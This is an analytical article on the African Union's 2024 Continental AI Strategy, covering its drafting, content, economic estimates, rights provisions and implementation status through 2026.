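# The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024

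## Who wrote the Strategy, why, and what force does it have?

The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy is the common policy on artificial intelligence (AI) of the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states. Its subtitle is "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". The AU's Executive Council, whose members are mainly foreign ministers, adopted the Strategy in Accra in July 2024. It is about sixty pages long and contains a survey of AI on the continent, fifteen areas for action and a work programme for 2025 to 2030.

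The AU Commission, the AU's permanent secretariat, drafted the Strategy and coordinates its implementation. A Specialised Technical Committee of ministers responsible for communication and information technology examined it before the Executive Council did. AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, contributed staff and also worked on its own AI papers.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) justifies its work by Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan, in which African states committed themselves to seven aspirations. A table in the Strategy lists a contribution from AI to each one: for example, AI in farming, health and schools under prosperity, a common AI market under integration, and work on disinformation under peace and security. Some of the links are weak (the entry for the seventh aspiration, global influence, contains little more than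 the words "AI Governance" and "AI investment"), but the table shows that AI entered AU policy as a means to goals that governments had already agreed.

### Five years of drafting

The first request came in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when the technology ministers met at Sharm El Sheikh in Egypt and asked member states to set up a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African stance, a continent-wide framework for building skills and institutions, and a think tank that would recommend joint projects. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), academics at Leeds and ETH Zurich, trace what followed in *Strategy as Governance*. The group first met in February 2021, with Egypt in the chair and the stated mission of producing a single African AI strategy, but did little for some time afterward.

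In May 2022 it emerged that AUDA-NEPAD and an AU expert panel on emerging technologies were leading a drafting effort. The two had already published a report on AI and African development in 2021. Outsiders could not tell whether this effort was the ministers' process or a separate one, and the two never fully merged. AUDA-NEPAD staff joined the task force for the Strategy, but in February 2025, seven months after the Strategy was adopted, the agency released its own Continental AI Roadmap on the sidelines of the AU summit in Addis Ababa. It described the roadmap as a "complementary resource". Yilma and Wodajo found that the roadmap made only high-level recommendations on governance.

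The Commission's own draft grew out of a Conceptual Framework that the technology ministers approved in Addis Ababa in November 2023. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its 44th session and told the Commission to hurry. In March 2024 Commission officials and the Strategy's drafters held a dialogue with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, partly to collect "best practices" for the text. In April the Commission ran four online consultations on the benefits of AI, its risks and ethics, African capabilities, and cooperation. A full draft was ready for validation in May.

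More than 130 ministers and experts met online between 11 and 13 June and unanimously endorsed the Strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact. At the meeting, Lesotho's minister, who chaired the committee's bureau, asked that global work on AI "alignment" take account of African needs. Both texts still had to go to the Executive Council, as stated in the last paragraphs of the African Union's press release, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), although its title suggests that adoption was complete. The Council adopted them at its 45th session, on 18 and 19 July, and the AU put the Strategy on its website on 9 August.

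Yilma and Wodajo call this process rushed and opaque, and describe the text as largely the product of a few months' work between April and July 2024. The dates support their view that it was rushed. A draft of about sixty pages existed within weeks of the April consultations, so either officials wrote very fast or much of the text was written before the public was consulted, and both possibilities reflect poorly on the consultations. "Opaque" is a little too strong for the last stage, since the May draft circulated outside the AU, and KICTANet, a Kenyan digital-policy network, hosts a copy.

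Officials ran the drafting. Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, led it, and Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer, coordinated the technical team. The acknowledgements list staff from other Commission departments, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU's police cooperation body, five regional economic communities, the African Development Bank, the Smart Africa alliance and the UN's Economic Commission for Africa. They also list about ten members of the working group and three people with no institution given: Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams. They list no AI company.

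UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, contributed more than staff. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the May version, credits it with "Technical and Financial support", while the July text mentions only technical support. Neither version gives a sum or specifies what the money covered. The drafters also drew on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, its method for assessing whether a country is ready for AI, its impact assessment for individual projects, and a policy brief on media literacy that supplies a good part of the section on that subject. They removed some references to UNESCO between versions, replacing May's call for member states to adapt its media literacy curricula with a July reference to "model resources" that meet international standards.

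### From the May draft to the July text

Most of the May draft's wording survived in the July version, but several changes were substantive, and the largest concerns money. The draft doubled as an implementation plan. It referred to an appendix with targets, a schedule and costs, and to a requirement for a placeholder sum of "ZZZ million". By July the drafters had removed the placeholder and the reference to the appendix. The Executive Council therefore adopted the Strategy without a cost estimate, and the AU called on the Commission to write a five-year implementation plan later.

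A second change concerns who represents the continent abroad. The May draft proposed an African Alliance on AI, a political bloc of high-level representatives from member states, regional communities and AU organs that would lead Africa's part in global debates. The July version gave the lead to the AU Commission, with a coordination mechanism under its oversight. The Commission drafted the Strategy, which may help explain its larger role. The change also had a practical advantage, because the Commission already existed, while an alliance would have needed founding, staffing and funding. The July version also replaced a regional AI Observatory with an Advisory Board that had nearly the same duties.

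The edits on rights are smaller but more revealing. The safety section of the May draft recommended effective regulation of AI-based surveillance, particularly where it hampers groups that defend other people's rights. The same section of the African Union's final text omits that recommendation and adds one on protecting children online. The executive summary no longer lists "ethnic minorities" among vulnerable groups or freedom of expression among the things AI might promote. The draft's warning that foreign AI could undermine "democratic sovereignty" refers to "national sovereignty" in the final version.

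No published record gives the reasons for these cuts, and some may only be tidying, but they tend to favour governments. They removed an explicit commitment by governments to regulate their own surveillance tools. The July text still names unlawful surveillance of citizens as a danger to democracy, and it still recommends independent national institutions to oversee AI and give people a way to seek redress.

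### The African Digital Compact and the UN talks

The AU was in a hurry in 2024 partly because the United Nations was negotiating a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI. The compact's first full draft came out in April, and member states were to adopt the final version at the Summit of the Future in September. The AU prepared the African Digital Compact with those talks in mind.

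This African compact covers digital policy as a whole under ten pillars, one of which is the "development and adoption of AI". One of that pillar's objectives is to develop and put in place robust AI governance, regulations, standards and codes of conduct, which matches the Strategy's first strategic objective almost word for word. The compact also encourages member states to base their national AI rules on the Strategy's principles and to align those rules across countries.

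When the Executive Council adopted the two texts together, it made three requests of member states, which Yilma and Wodajo take from the Council's decision:

- to support the implementation of both the African Digital Compact and the Strategy;
- to have their diplomatic missions at the United Nations argue for the African Digital Compact's main recommendations in the Global Digital Compact negotiations and at the Summit of the Future;
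- to take an active part in global talks on AI governance and promote the Strategy there.

Yilma and Wodajo base their central claim about the Strategy's purpose on this decision and on a speech by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission. He told the Council in Accra that the two documents would serve as "advocacy instruments in favour of the African Common Position" in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. They conclude that the overriding aim was to put an African contribution into a global framework, and that setting a framework for Africa was at best secondary. On their reading, the Strategy was never meant as a permanent continental policy, so it can hardly count as an instrument of AI governance at all.

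Other statements from that summer support them. The June press release presents both texts as Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact and the Summit of the Future. Arthur-Mensah (2024) reports in *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa* that Commissioner Abou-Zeid told journalists, on the day the Council finished its session, that the AU had already sent the Strategy to the United Nations to set out Africa's position.

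The Strategy's contents fit the claim less well. It sets out a programme from 2025 to 2030, with a review in 2027, and asks for "domestication", the AU's word for a member state turning a continental text into its own policy or law. A paper written for a negotiation ending in September 2024 would need neither the programme nor the request. In her foreword, Abou-Zeid urges governments to speed up domestication, and the chapter on implementation gives them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for it. African participation in global AI governance is one of fifteen action areas and takes up about two pages.

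The history also only partly fits this explanation. In 2019 the ministers asked for a capacity-building framework and a think tank as well as a common stance, five years before the Global Digital Compact had a first draft. The Council's decision is mixed evidence too. Its first request is about implementation, and in the request that deals specifically with the Global Digital Compact, the Council tells diplomats to press the recommendations of the African Digital Compact and does not mention the Strategy.

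The UN talks seem more likely to explain the Strategy's timing than its content. The project had been moving slowly, and a deadline gave officials a reason to finish it. Faki was also speaking to foreign ministers, so a negotiation ten weeks away was a natural argument for the Strategy. Yilma and Wodajo partly concede this when they write, elsewhere in the same article, that giving member states a framework for national strategies "appears to be the primary goal" of the text.

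Other AU documents suggest that the Strategy can serve both purposes, addressing audiences in New York and in African capitals at once. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) examined 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. It found that the AU used AI policy to mobilise its own institutions and to assert an African approach to AI before the material means for one existed.

### What the talks produced

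UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Its main results on AI governance were an international scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance. Yilma and Wodajo point out that an agreement whose AI provisions mostly created these two institutions left hardly any room for the African cultures, beliefs and values Faki had stressed in his speech, or for a common African position, which the AU had in any case framed vaguely. The timing cannot have helped, since negotiators had been working from a published draft for about three months by the time the Executive Council adopted its advocacy instruments.

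The dialogue has since begun, with a first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments met with companies, academics, civil society and engineers, and one purpose was to give countries with little AI capacity a larger say than before. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) traces the dialogue to an advisory body on AI that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023, and lists the four UN offices that run its secretariat: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, the UN's office for digital technologies and the Secretary-General's own office.

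Accounts differ on whether a seat brings Africa influence. Musoni and Mabika, in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, argue that the continent moved from bystander to active participant during 2025 and that it should write rules jointly with Europe. A report by the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, and France's development finance agency is more pessimistic. According to iAfrica (2026), its main finding is that African regulators have become much more capable but have not gained meaningful influence over global AI rules, and that the political window for changing this is closing. The two views are compatible, since a delegation can be active in every meeting and still have little effect on the final text.

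Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, examines this gap between presence and influence. The paper starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's well-known account of three centres of digital power: the United States, where private enterprise leads; China, which combines state direction with industrial capacity; and Europe, which works largely through regulation. Spiniello accepts Bradford's explanation of how their rules spread. Foreign firms follow European law because they want access to the European market. American companies run platforms and cloud services around the world, and Chinese finance and equipment have shaped telecommunications and public infrastructure abroad. Procurement decisions, technical standards and the cost of switching supplier then determine which rules take effect in a given country.

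The AU has few such levers. Spiniello objects that the scheme treats everyone outside the three centres as a recipient of European rules, American platforms or Chinese infrastructure, and so overlooks other sources of priorities for AI rules. Spiniello's counter-example is the Strategy, through which African governments can state shared priorities and align their positions before an international negotiation reaches its final stage, while the wording can still change. Spiniello reads it alongside older AU texts on cybersecurity, data policy and freedom of expression, and does not treat any one of them as proof of a fourth empire. The article's harder question is how the AU can shape norms when participation is formally broad but "control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts remains concentrated".

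Yilma and Wodajo see "advocacy" as what the AU settled for when it might have governed, whereas Spiniello sees agreeing on a position early as a way to influence rules, and perhaps the main one open to a union of states without large AI firms. The Strategy includes some measures for this, such as workshops to agree common African positions before major global events. But Spiniello's argument depends on the AU acting early, and in 2024 it was late. The Geneva dialogue is a fairer test, because this time the common text existed two years beforehand.

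### No treaty and no regulator

The Strategy is a policy document that the Executive Council adopted by decision, and it does not bind any state. Governments have no articles to sign or ratify and face no penalty for ignoring it. It creates no regulator, and its ethics board, advisory board and expert group are only proposals. The AU undertakes to monitor progress with an index and an online dashboard, which can embarrass governments that fall behind.

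A state ordinarily domesticates a treaty by changing its law, but member states are to domesticate the Strategy "by developing and implementing their national AI strategies". A government could do so without passing any legislation. Yilma and Wodajo consider this inconsistent, because elsewhere in the text the AU tells governments to review and amend their laws on data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property and many other subjects.

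Strategies can lead to law. The European Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018 and, that December, a coordinated plan which suggested that existing rules on safety and liability had gaps. The binding AI Act followed in 2024. Yilma and Wodajo find no comparable route from the AU's text to a continental treaty or even to softer common rules. That is slightly too harsh, because the AU's planned actions include model AI legislation that member states could adapt and a regional instrument on sharing data across borders. Both would be steps towards common rules, though each government could decline the model law.

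Nobody at the AU has publicly explained why it chose a strategy over something stronger, but one reason may be how long its only binding treaty in the field took to enter into force. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, on cybersecurity and personal data protection, in 2014, but it entered into force only on 8 June 2023, after governments had put off ratifying it for years. A strategy needed only one session of the Executive Council, but it isn't binding, so any legal duty on a developer or a ministry has to come from national law. That work is at an early stage. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u count more than a dozen African states with some kind of AI policy, while Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled draft AI laws.

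## What does the Strategy want AI to do for Africa, and on what terms?

The Strategy makes its argument across the whole document rather than in one place. It argues that AI can speed up development that African governments already want in farming, health, schools and public services. But most African countries lack the data, computing power, skilled people and money to benefit from AI, and the gap with richer countries is a growing worry. The Strategy therefore wants governments to build these capabilities first, and to develop and use AI only in ways that respect human rights and African values. It calls this approach "development-oriented", though commentators call it development-first.

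Under the Strategy's timetable, governments and AU bodies are to spend 2025 and 2026 mainly on rules, national strategies, fundraising and training, and core projects start only in 2028. The long-term vision is a prosperous and integrated Africa in which "responsible, ethical and African-centric AI" supports inclusive growth. The African Union defines AI broadly, to cover computer systems that simulate human intelligence, for instance by learning, predicting or recommending, to reach objectives that people have chosen. This includes both a phone app that recognises crop disease and a large chatbot.

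### The eight principles

The Strategy sets out its conditions in eight guiding principles: Local First; People-centred; Human Rights and Human Dignity; Peace and Prosperity; Inclusion and Diversity; Ethics and Transparency; Cooperation and Integration; and Skills Development, Public Awareness and Education. The principles overlap a good deal. For example, People-centred repeats a sentence from Local First almost word for word.

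Under the Local First principle, people who make, use or assess AI in Africa should prioritise African problems, such as healthcare delivery, food security, clean energy and water management, and look for African solutions. The principle describes the growth of local talent as "paramount" and calls for respect for cultural values and customs. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy*, CIPIT, a technology-law centre in Nairobi, welcomes the principle for moving control over the design and regulation of AI towards Africa. It adds that states at very different stages of development will need specific guidelines for applying it. The Strategy cites CIPIT data showing that more than 2,400 African organisations are already working on AI innovation, 41% of them start-ups.

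Local First sets priorities but does not restrict trade or tell ministries to prefer African suppliers. The Strategy also recommends partnerships with private companies to obtain advanced AI. A government could use an American or Chinese model to forecast its harvests and still comply with Local First.

The principle of Human Rights and Human Dignity has the firmest wording of the eight and is the only one that contains the word "always". Under it, AI systems in Africa "will always uphold human dignity", along with gender equality and all the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and related instruments. The Strategy is not binding and the principle creates no new duty, but it refers to binding law. The African Charter is a treaty, so the states that have ratified it already owe these rights to anyone an AI system affects.

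These two principles can conflict, because some customs disadvantage women. The Strategy does not state whether custom or equality should prevail, but the word "always" suggests that equality should.

### What the human rights commission had asked for

The AU's own human rights body had taken a position on AI more than three years earlier. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which is separate from the AU Commission, has 11 members and sits in Banjul. It interprets the Charter and addresses complaints of violations, as Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa* explains. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), usually known as Resolution 473, asked states to:

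- keep the development and use of AI compatible with the Charter;
- adapt imported AI to African needs, and give African values serious weight in writing rules;
- make AI decisions easy to understand for the people they affect;
- work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework;
- keep AI with far-reaching consequences under "meaningful human control", and codify such control as a human rights principle.

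It also asked the AU to work urgently towards a regional regulatory framework, and promised a study of its own.

The Strategy meets several of the resolution's requests. It cites the Charter, calls for AI systems that can explain their decisions, and offers model legislation in place of the requested regional framework. The important omission is human control, which the Strategy summarises accurately in its survey of earlier initiatives but does not address in any of its principles or actions.

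The Strategy was also written without the promised study. The human rights commission was still seeking comments on a draft in spring 2025, months after the Executive Council adopted the Strategy. According to the Centre for Human Rights' *Have your say*, commissioners Solomon Ayele Dersso and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo led the work.

### Ubuntu and "cultural renaissance"

Ubuntu is an ethical idea from southern Africa, often put as "a person is a person through other people". Resolution 473 defines it as the shared humanity that connects everyone, whereas the Strategy's summary describes a value that "respects collective community over individuality". Shared humanity is compatible with individual rights, but a government could use the idea of putting the community first to override them, for example to justify cameras in the name of a safer neighbourhood.

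Ubuntu appears only twice in the Strategy, in the summary and in the table on Agenda 2063, and none of the eight principles mentions it. The nearest practical equivalent is a suggestion that people assessing an AI system's impact might consult the communities it affects. In an article summarised by Yilma and Wodajo, Nanjala Nyabola objects to superficial uses of Ubuntu in AI ethics and wants more serious work with African ideas about personhood, relationships and dependence on nature. She still thinks the Strategy is heading in the right direction, at least in its ethical demands.

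The Strategy includes "cultural renaissance" in its mission but does not define it. Its recommendations suggest that it includes language technology for African languages, digitisation for languages with little material online, and AI that helps preserve heritage. Economic growth alone would not produce much of this, because a company has little reason to build speech recognition for a language with few speakers.

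The Strategy is inconsistent about culture. Its summary lists culture as a priority sector, but the chapter on priority sectors covers only agriculture, health, education and climate. The Strategy argues that slow digitisation has made African heritage less vulnerable to misuse by AI, but it also identifies the lack of data in African languages as a barrier to useful tools. Both may be true, but a country that digitises its archives to get better tools gives up some of that protection.

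### Six themes and fifteen areas of action

The summary and foreword list five focus areas, while section 2.4 lists six. The extra one is governance, which the summary includes under risk. The mismatch looks like an editing slip and does not change the fifteen action areas, which the table groups under the six focus areas using the Strategy's numbering.

| Focus area | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Governance and regulation, regional and national |
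| Benefits for development and culture | 2. AI in the public sector; 3. AI in priority sectors; 4. AI in private companies; 5. Start-ups |
| Capabilities | 6. Datasets and computing; 7. Information integrity and media literacy; 8. Skills and talent; 9. Research and innovation |
| Risks | 10. Ethical principles; 11. Technical standards for safety and security |
| Investment | 12. Public and private investment |
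| Cooperation | 13. Cooperation within Africa; 14. Participation in global AI governance; 15. Partnerships with the rest of the world |

The sixth action area matters most to the argument, and the Strategy describes the problem well. It gives Africa 15% of the world's people (18% twelve pages later) but only 1.8% of its large data centres. Existing centres meet about a tenth of African demand. Power cuts are so common that generators are often the main source of electricity. Most countries' universities lack computers with advanced graphics processors, the chips that AI work requires, and poor bandwidth makes it hard to use machines abroad. Most data in public and private hands is inaccessible, while "a handful of companies" have most of the data on the African population.

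The Strategy's remedies are much weaker. It calls investment in computing important, but the actions it lists are data policies, shared pools of data, research on what infrastructure Africa needs, and forums to encourage investment. None of these commits anyone to build a data centre or buy a processor. Turobov cites an AU count of about 590 million Africans without electricity and warns that ambition can come to exceed what institutions can deliver.

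The Strategy makes agriculture one of its top three sectors on the grounds that Africa has an agrarian economy. It lists uses for AI in irrigation, soil monitoring, weather forecasting and the detection of pests and disease. Small projects already diagnose crop diseases, predict prices and give farmers advice or access to financial services. The Strategy names none of them, although a 2021 AU document that Turobov quotes had picked out Promagric, which identifies crop disease from a photograph.

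The Strategy concludes that Africa needs to "document and share" what exists. It recommends that countries exchange experience, and it calls for designating centres of excellence to build a knowledge base, supporting member states and raising awareness of benefits and risks. The section does not specify any crop, number of farmers, budget, deadline, responsible ministry or risk.

A knowledge base would have some value, because it could save a ministry from paying for a tool that has already failed in a neighbouring country, but it would fall far short of providing food security. The Strategy also calls for AI early-warning systems for floods, droughts and hurricanes, and for health tools aimed at infectious disease and at maternal and child health. These proposals are somewhat better because a government could turn either into a project.

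### The economic case

The Strategy's two main estimates of what AI could add to African output start from global studies. One uses an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could add US$2.2 to US$4.4 trillion a year worldwide. The Strategy assumes that Africa captures 5% of this gain, or US$110 to US$220 billion a year.

The multiplication is correct, but the Strategy gives no source or argument for the 5%, and it looks optimistic. The Strategy puts Africa's combined GDP at about US$3.4 trillion. It also cites a global gain from AI of US$15.7 trillion, equal to 14% of world GDP, which implies a world economy of about US$112 trillion in 2030. Africa's GDP is roughly 3% of that. This is only a rough check, because it compares Africa's GDP now with world GDP in 2030. Still, the Strategy assumes that a continent short of data, computers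 and engineers will get a larger share of the gains from AI than its share of the world economy.

The other estimate contains an error. The Strategy attributes to the accounting and consulting firm PwC the claim that AI could add up to US$1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". Africa's GDP is US$3.4 trillion, so 6% of it is about US$0.2 trillion, and US$1.5 trillion is 44%.

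The footnote leads to a report in which PwC (2017) estimated how much AI would add to each region's GDP in 2030, in 2016 prices and at market exchange rates. North America would gain US$3.7 trillion, or 14.5%, and together with China would receive 70% of the worldwide gain. The report gives a dollar figure for Africa only as part of a larger group. BusinessDay reports a gain of US$1.2 trillion, or 5.6%, for "Africa, Oceania, and other Asian markets", which implies a combined economy of about US$21 trillion, some six times Africa's.

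The "6%" is probably PwC's 5.6% rounded up. The US$1.5 trillion is harder to explain, because it is larger than PwC's figure for the whole group. It may be a tenth of the global US$15.7 trillion, since the Strategy refers elsewhere, without a source, to "capturing just 10% of the global AI market". If so, it is based on another assumed share, twice the 5%. Applying PwC's 5.6% to the Strategy's GDP figure would give about US$190 billion, an eighth of the US$1.5 trillion.

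Even the corrected figure is a projection. PwC's *Macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) describes the method as complex, multi-stage modelling, and the results depend on how fast the modellers expect each region to adopt AI. International Finance reports that PwC expected gains below 6% in developing countries because adoption there would be much slower. Malinga's *AI adoption to enable African businesses to unlock growth* (2025) reports that PwC's newer work also puts Africa behind, with a possible gain by 2035 of 4.9 percentage points of GDP, compared with up to 15 worldwide. The drafters used the large number instead of the finding about slow adoption, which supports their view that capabilities come first.

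Just before citing McKinsey's figure of US$1.5 trillion, the Strategy says that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa "is lacking", and it later adds that AI's effects on jobs there are not well understood. Such limited evidence does not support the figure, but it is a reason to run trials and measure the results. For public services, the Strategy does recommend starting with "small-scale and experimental projects".

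### Rights and the police

The Strategy includes policing, tax collection and traffic management among the public services that AI can improve, and suggests that data from connected sensors could help prevent crime. It also warns against unlawful surveillance. These positions are technically compatible because police can use AI lawfully, but governments write the laws that decide what their police may do. If a statute lets officers scan every face in a market, a warning about unlawful surveillance does not help the people there unless a court or commission tests the statute against the Charter.

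Besides independent oversight bodies, the Strategy proposes public registers that list the AI systems in use, the groups they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. It does not specify whether the registers should include police systems. Between May and July 2024, the drafters dropped a recommendation to regulate AI surveillance.

CIPIT's researchers show how easily the principles can support police use of AI. Under Peace and Prosperity, they count it as a benefit that predictive analytics help police decide where to send officers. They discuss biased data under a different principle and do not connect it to policing, although software that learns from past arrests can keep sending officers to the same districts. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights started with the danger when, in 2021, it named law enforcement and border control among the uses of AI that affect the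 rights to life, privacy, liberty, equality and assembly.

Mujib Jimoh, whose article Yilma and Wodajo also summarise, describes how a rights-based approach might begin with the duty of states to respect, protect and fulfil Charter rights, and give the human rights commission a larger role. The Strategy instead begins with development and adds rights as a condition. Its defenders can reply that a policy paper need not repeat duties the Charter already imposes, and that people could complain to the oversight bodies. That reply is reasonable for most uses of AI but weaker for policing, because someone objecting to a face-recognition camera would have to argue from general rights, with no specific rule to cite.

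### How African is the text?

Yilma and Wodajo argue that much of the Strategy follows concepts and principles from Western intergovernmental bodies and neglects African systems of ethics and knowledge. Their best example is a sentence on "emerging best practices" that refers African governments to the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a British AI regulation, although Canada had not enacted its bill and Britain had not formally introduced one. Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, calls such borrowing "regulatory mimicry". Effoduh argues that African institutions adopt foreign rules with little adaptation to local legal traditions, and that this preserves hierarchies from colonial rule and leaves African governments less room to make their own policy.

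Beyond law, the Strategy also borrows its economic estimates from consultancies, its list of generative AI threats from a British government paper, and its assessment tools from UNESCO.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, consider the Strategy African-centric, pointing to how it classifies risk. It groups harms by what they threaten, including the environment and African values, whereas the EU's law ranks AI systems from minimal to unacceptable risk. Okolo and Raji link the environmental category to pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, which they blame mainly on companies from richer countries. Turobov also finds that AU documents consistently reject imported ethics, and cites a 2018 proposal for a Pan-African charter on ethical AI.

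This reply works for the Strategy's aims and its choice of risks. Foreign origin is also a poor test of whether a tool suits Africa. UNESCO's member states, including African ones, adopted its AI recommendation unanimously, and a cyberattack on a power grid is much the same threat in Nairobi as in London. Imported laws deserve more suspicion because they may assume regulators with staff and budgets that many African states lack. The imported economic estimates are the hardest to defend. PwC's dollar figure combines Africa with Oceania and much of Asia, so it is of very little use to an African finance minister.

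Experts from across the continent contributed to the Strategy, but CIPIT's researchers think its drafters did not give enough weight to the most vulnerable users. They want disabled people, women and rural residents to have a way to report how the Strategy works in practice.

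## How much of the Strategy has been carried out?

The Strategy schedules preparation for 2024, a first phase for 2025 and 2026, a review for 2027, and a second phase for the core projects from 2028. By the end of the first phase in December 2026, the African Union promised to set up an advisory board and centres of excellence, as well as lay the groundwork on rules, strategies, funding and skills. Governments have made more publicly visible progress on these promises than the AU's own institutions. At least 14 states now have a national AI strategy, up from six in 2024. The AU has held high-level meetings and set up an advisory group on AI and security, but as of April 2026 the regional fund had been requested but not created.

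### Seven promises

Of the seven promises in the table, only the advisory board and the centres of excellence had to be in place by the end of 2026. Promises marked "Not checked" may or may not have been carried out.

| Promise | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | No date given | AU officials refer to it; no published text found |
| AI advisory board | 2025–2026 | No separate board found |
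| Centres of excellence | 2025–2026 | One African centre under consideration in April 2026; other designations not checked |
| African AI readiness index | No date given | Not checked |
| Monitoring portal | No date given | Not checked |
| Regional fund for responsible AI | No date given | Not yet set up in April 2026; later status not checked |
| Two forums on "Financing Responsible AI for Africa" | 2025–2030 | Not checked; not overdue |

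The implementation plan probably exists in some form. In April 2025, Future Media News (2025) carried a release in which the AU said it was already supporting member states "through its five-year Implementation Plan". But no public copy has turned up, so outsiders have little to measure the AU's progress against.

The AU has one expert body on AI, though it is not the promised advisory board. In June 2024, a month before the Executive Council adopted the Strategy, the AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, asked for an advisory group on AI in governance and military affairs. The group first met in March 2025, according to a statement by the Commission's chairperson (African Union, 2025). Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* treats this group as the expert group on peace and security that the Strategy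 proposes. The advisory board was meant to have a wider role, including gathering data on AI's economic and social effects. A group that reports to a security organ is unlikely to advise ministries on civilian uses of AI, such as apps that detect crop disease.

The available evidence suggests that the centres of excellence are behind schedule. The African Union's *Communiqué* (2026), from a ministerial meeting on 16 April, records that the Peace and Security Council told the Commission to "explore" setting up an African Centre of Excellence on AI. The phase in which the AU was to designate such centres had eight months left. The council also asked member states to speed up their work on the Strategy, and asked the Commission to finish a study and a common African position on AI, peace and development.

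The AU has done better at putting AI on the agenda of its meetings, which the Strategy also asks for. In May 2025 the Commission and the Ethiopian government held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa with participants from more than 40 African countries. According to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), the communiqué declared AI a strategic priority and promised joint work on infrastructure, data and skills. In February 2026 the AU's heads of state made Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the AU's "champion" for AI and digital health. Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency, listed the post among health appointments and promised him technical support. The heads of state also chose a theme for 2027 that combines new technologies with the single African air transport market.

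The African Union's attention to AI has been uneven, however. Its summary of the Executive Council's July 2026 session covers water, medicines, budgets and treaty ratification, but not AI (African Union, 2026). The full decisions may mention it.

### National strategies

The Strategy's annex lists six countries that had a stand-alone AI strategy in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. By April 2026 there were 13, according to *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026), a brief for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The additions were Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Ghana, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia.

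Tombe and Kilungu list Kenya among 14 countries still drafting a national AI strategy, but the Kenyan government had already published one for 2025 to 2030. Counting Kenya, at least 14 states have a strategy, about a quarter of the AU's members. About as many are still working on one, including Gabon, where officials and development partners had just reviewed a draft for 2026 to 2030, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026).

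The AU cannot take credit for the whole increase. Several governments were already writing strategies in July 2024, as the Strategy acknowledges, and some would probably have published theirs without it. The AU's contribution is hard to measure because nobody has published an account of which governments used the text, or how.

Some national AI plans are far more concrete than the continental strategy. Kenya's strategy and its implementation roadmap set a target of more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027, according to Williams (2026) in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*. The first two phases of that network connected all 47 counties, and the current phase is meant to reach 1,450 sub-counties. Kenya also plans data centres, cloud capacity, and computing platforms and datasets for training models locally.

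Publishing a strategy is an easy test to pass, though, and a poor guide to where AI is growing. South Africa is still at what Williams calls the framework stage, yet South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt together received over 83% of funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025. Lerato Mataboge, the AU Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, cited that figure at the Addis Ababa dialogue to warn that AI could widen the gap between African countries.

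Tombe and Kilungu have no information on a national AI strategy in 23 countries, among them Sudan, Somalia, Mali and the Central African Republic, and they argue that countries in conflict stand to lose most from having none. The Strategy rightly promises support tailored to each country's level of development, but it does not specify what support each country would get.

Regional blocs may help countries that don't yet have their own AI strategies. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a draft AI strategy for the Community went before its ministers in November 2026. Somalia and South Sudan are members and have no national strategies yet, so a common text could give both countries something to work from.

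### Laws and oversight

Legislation has moved more slowly. Besides the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills, a June 2026 allAfrica article by Yilma and Mutung'u mentions a draft law in Morocco. Ethiopia and Kenya have published strategies, but in April Tombe and Kilungu described Morocco as still drafting one, so it appears to have started on a law before finishing its strategy.

Tombe and Kilungu find that none of the independent oversight bodies the Strategy recommends exists yet. Kenya has a task force, Mauritius a working group, and Egypt and Zambia national councils, but these are all government bodies with limited oversight powers. Data protection and cybersecurity laws cover some of the issues that independent bodies would oversee.

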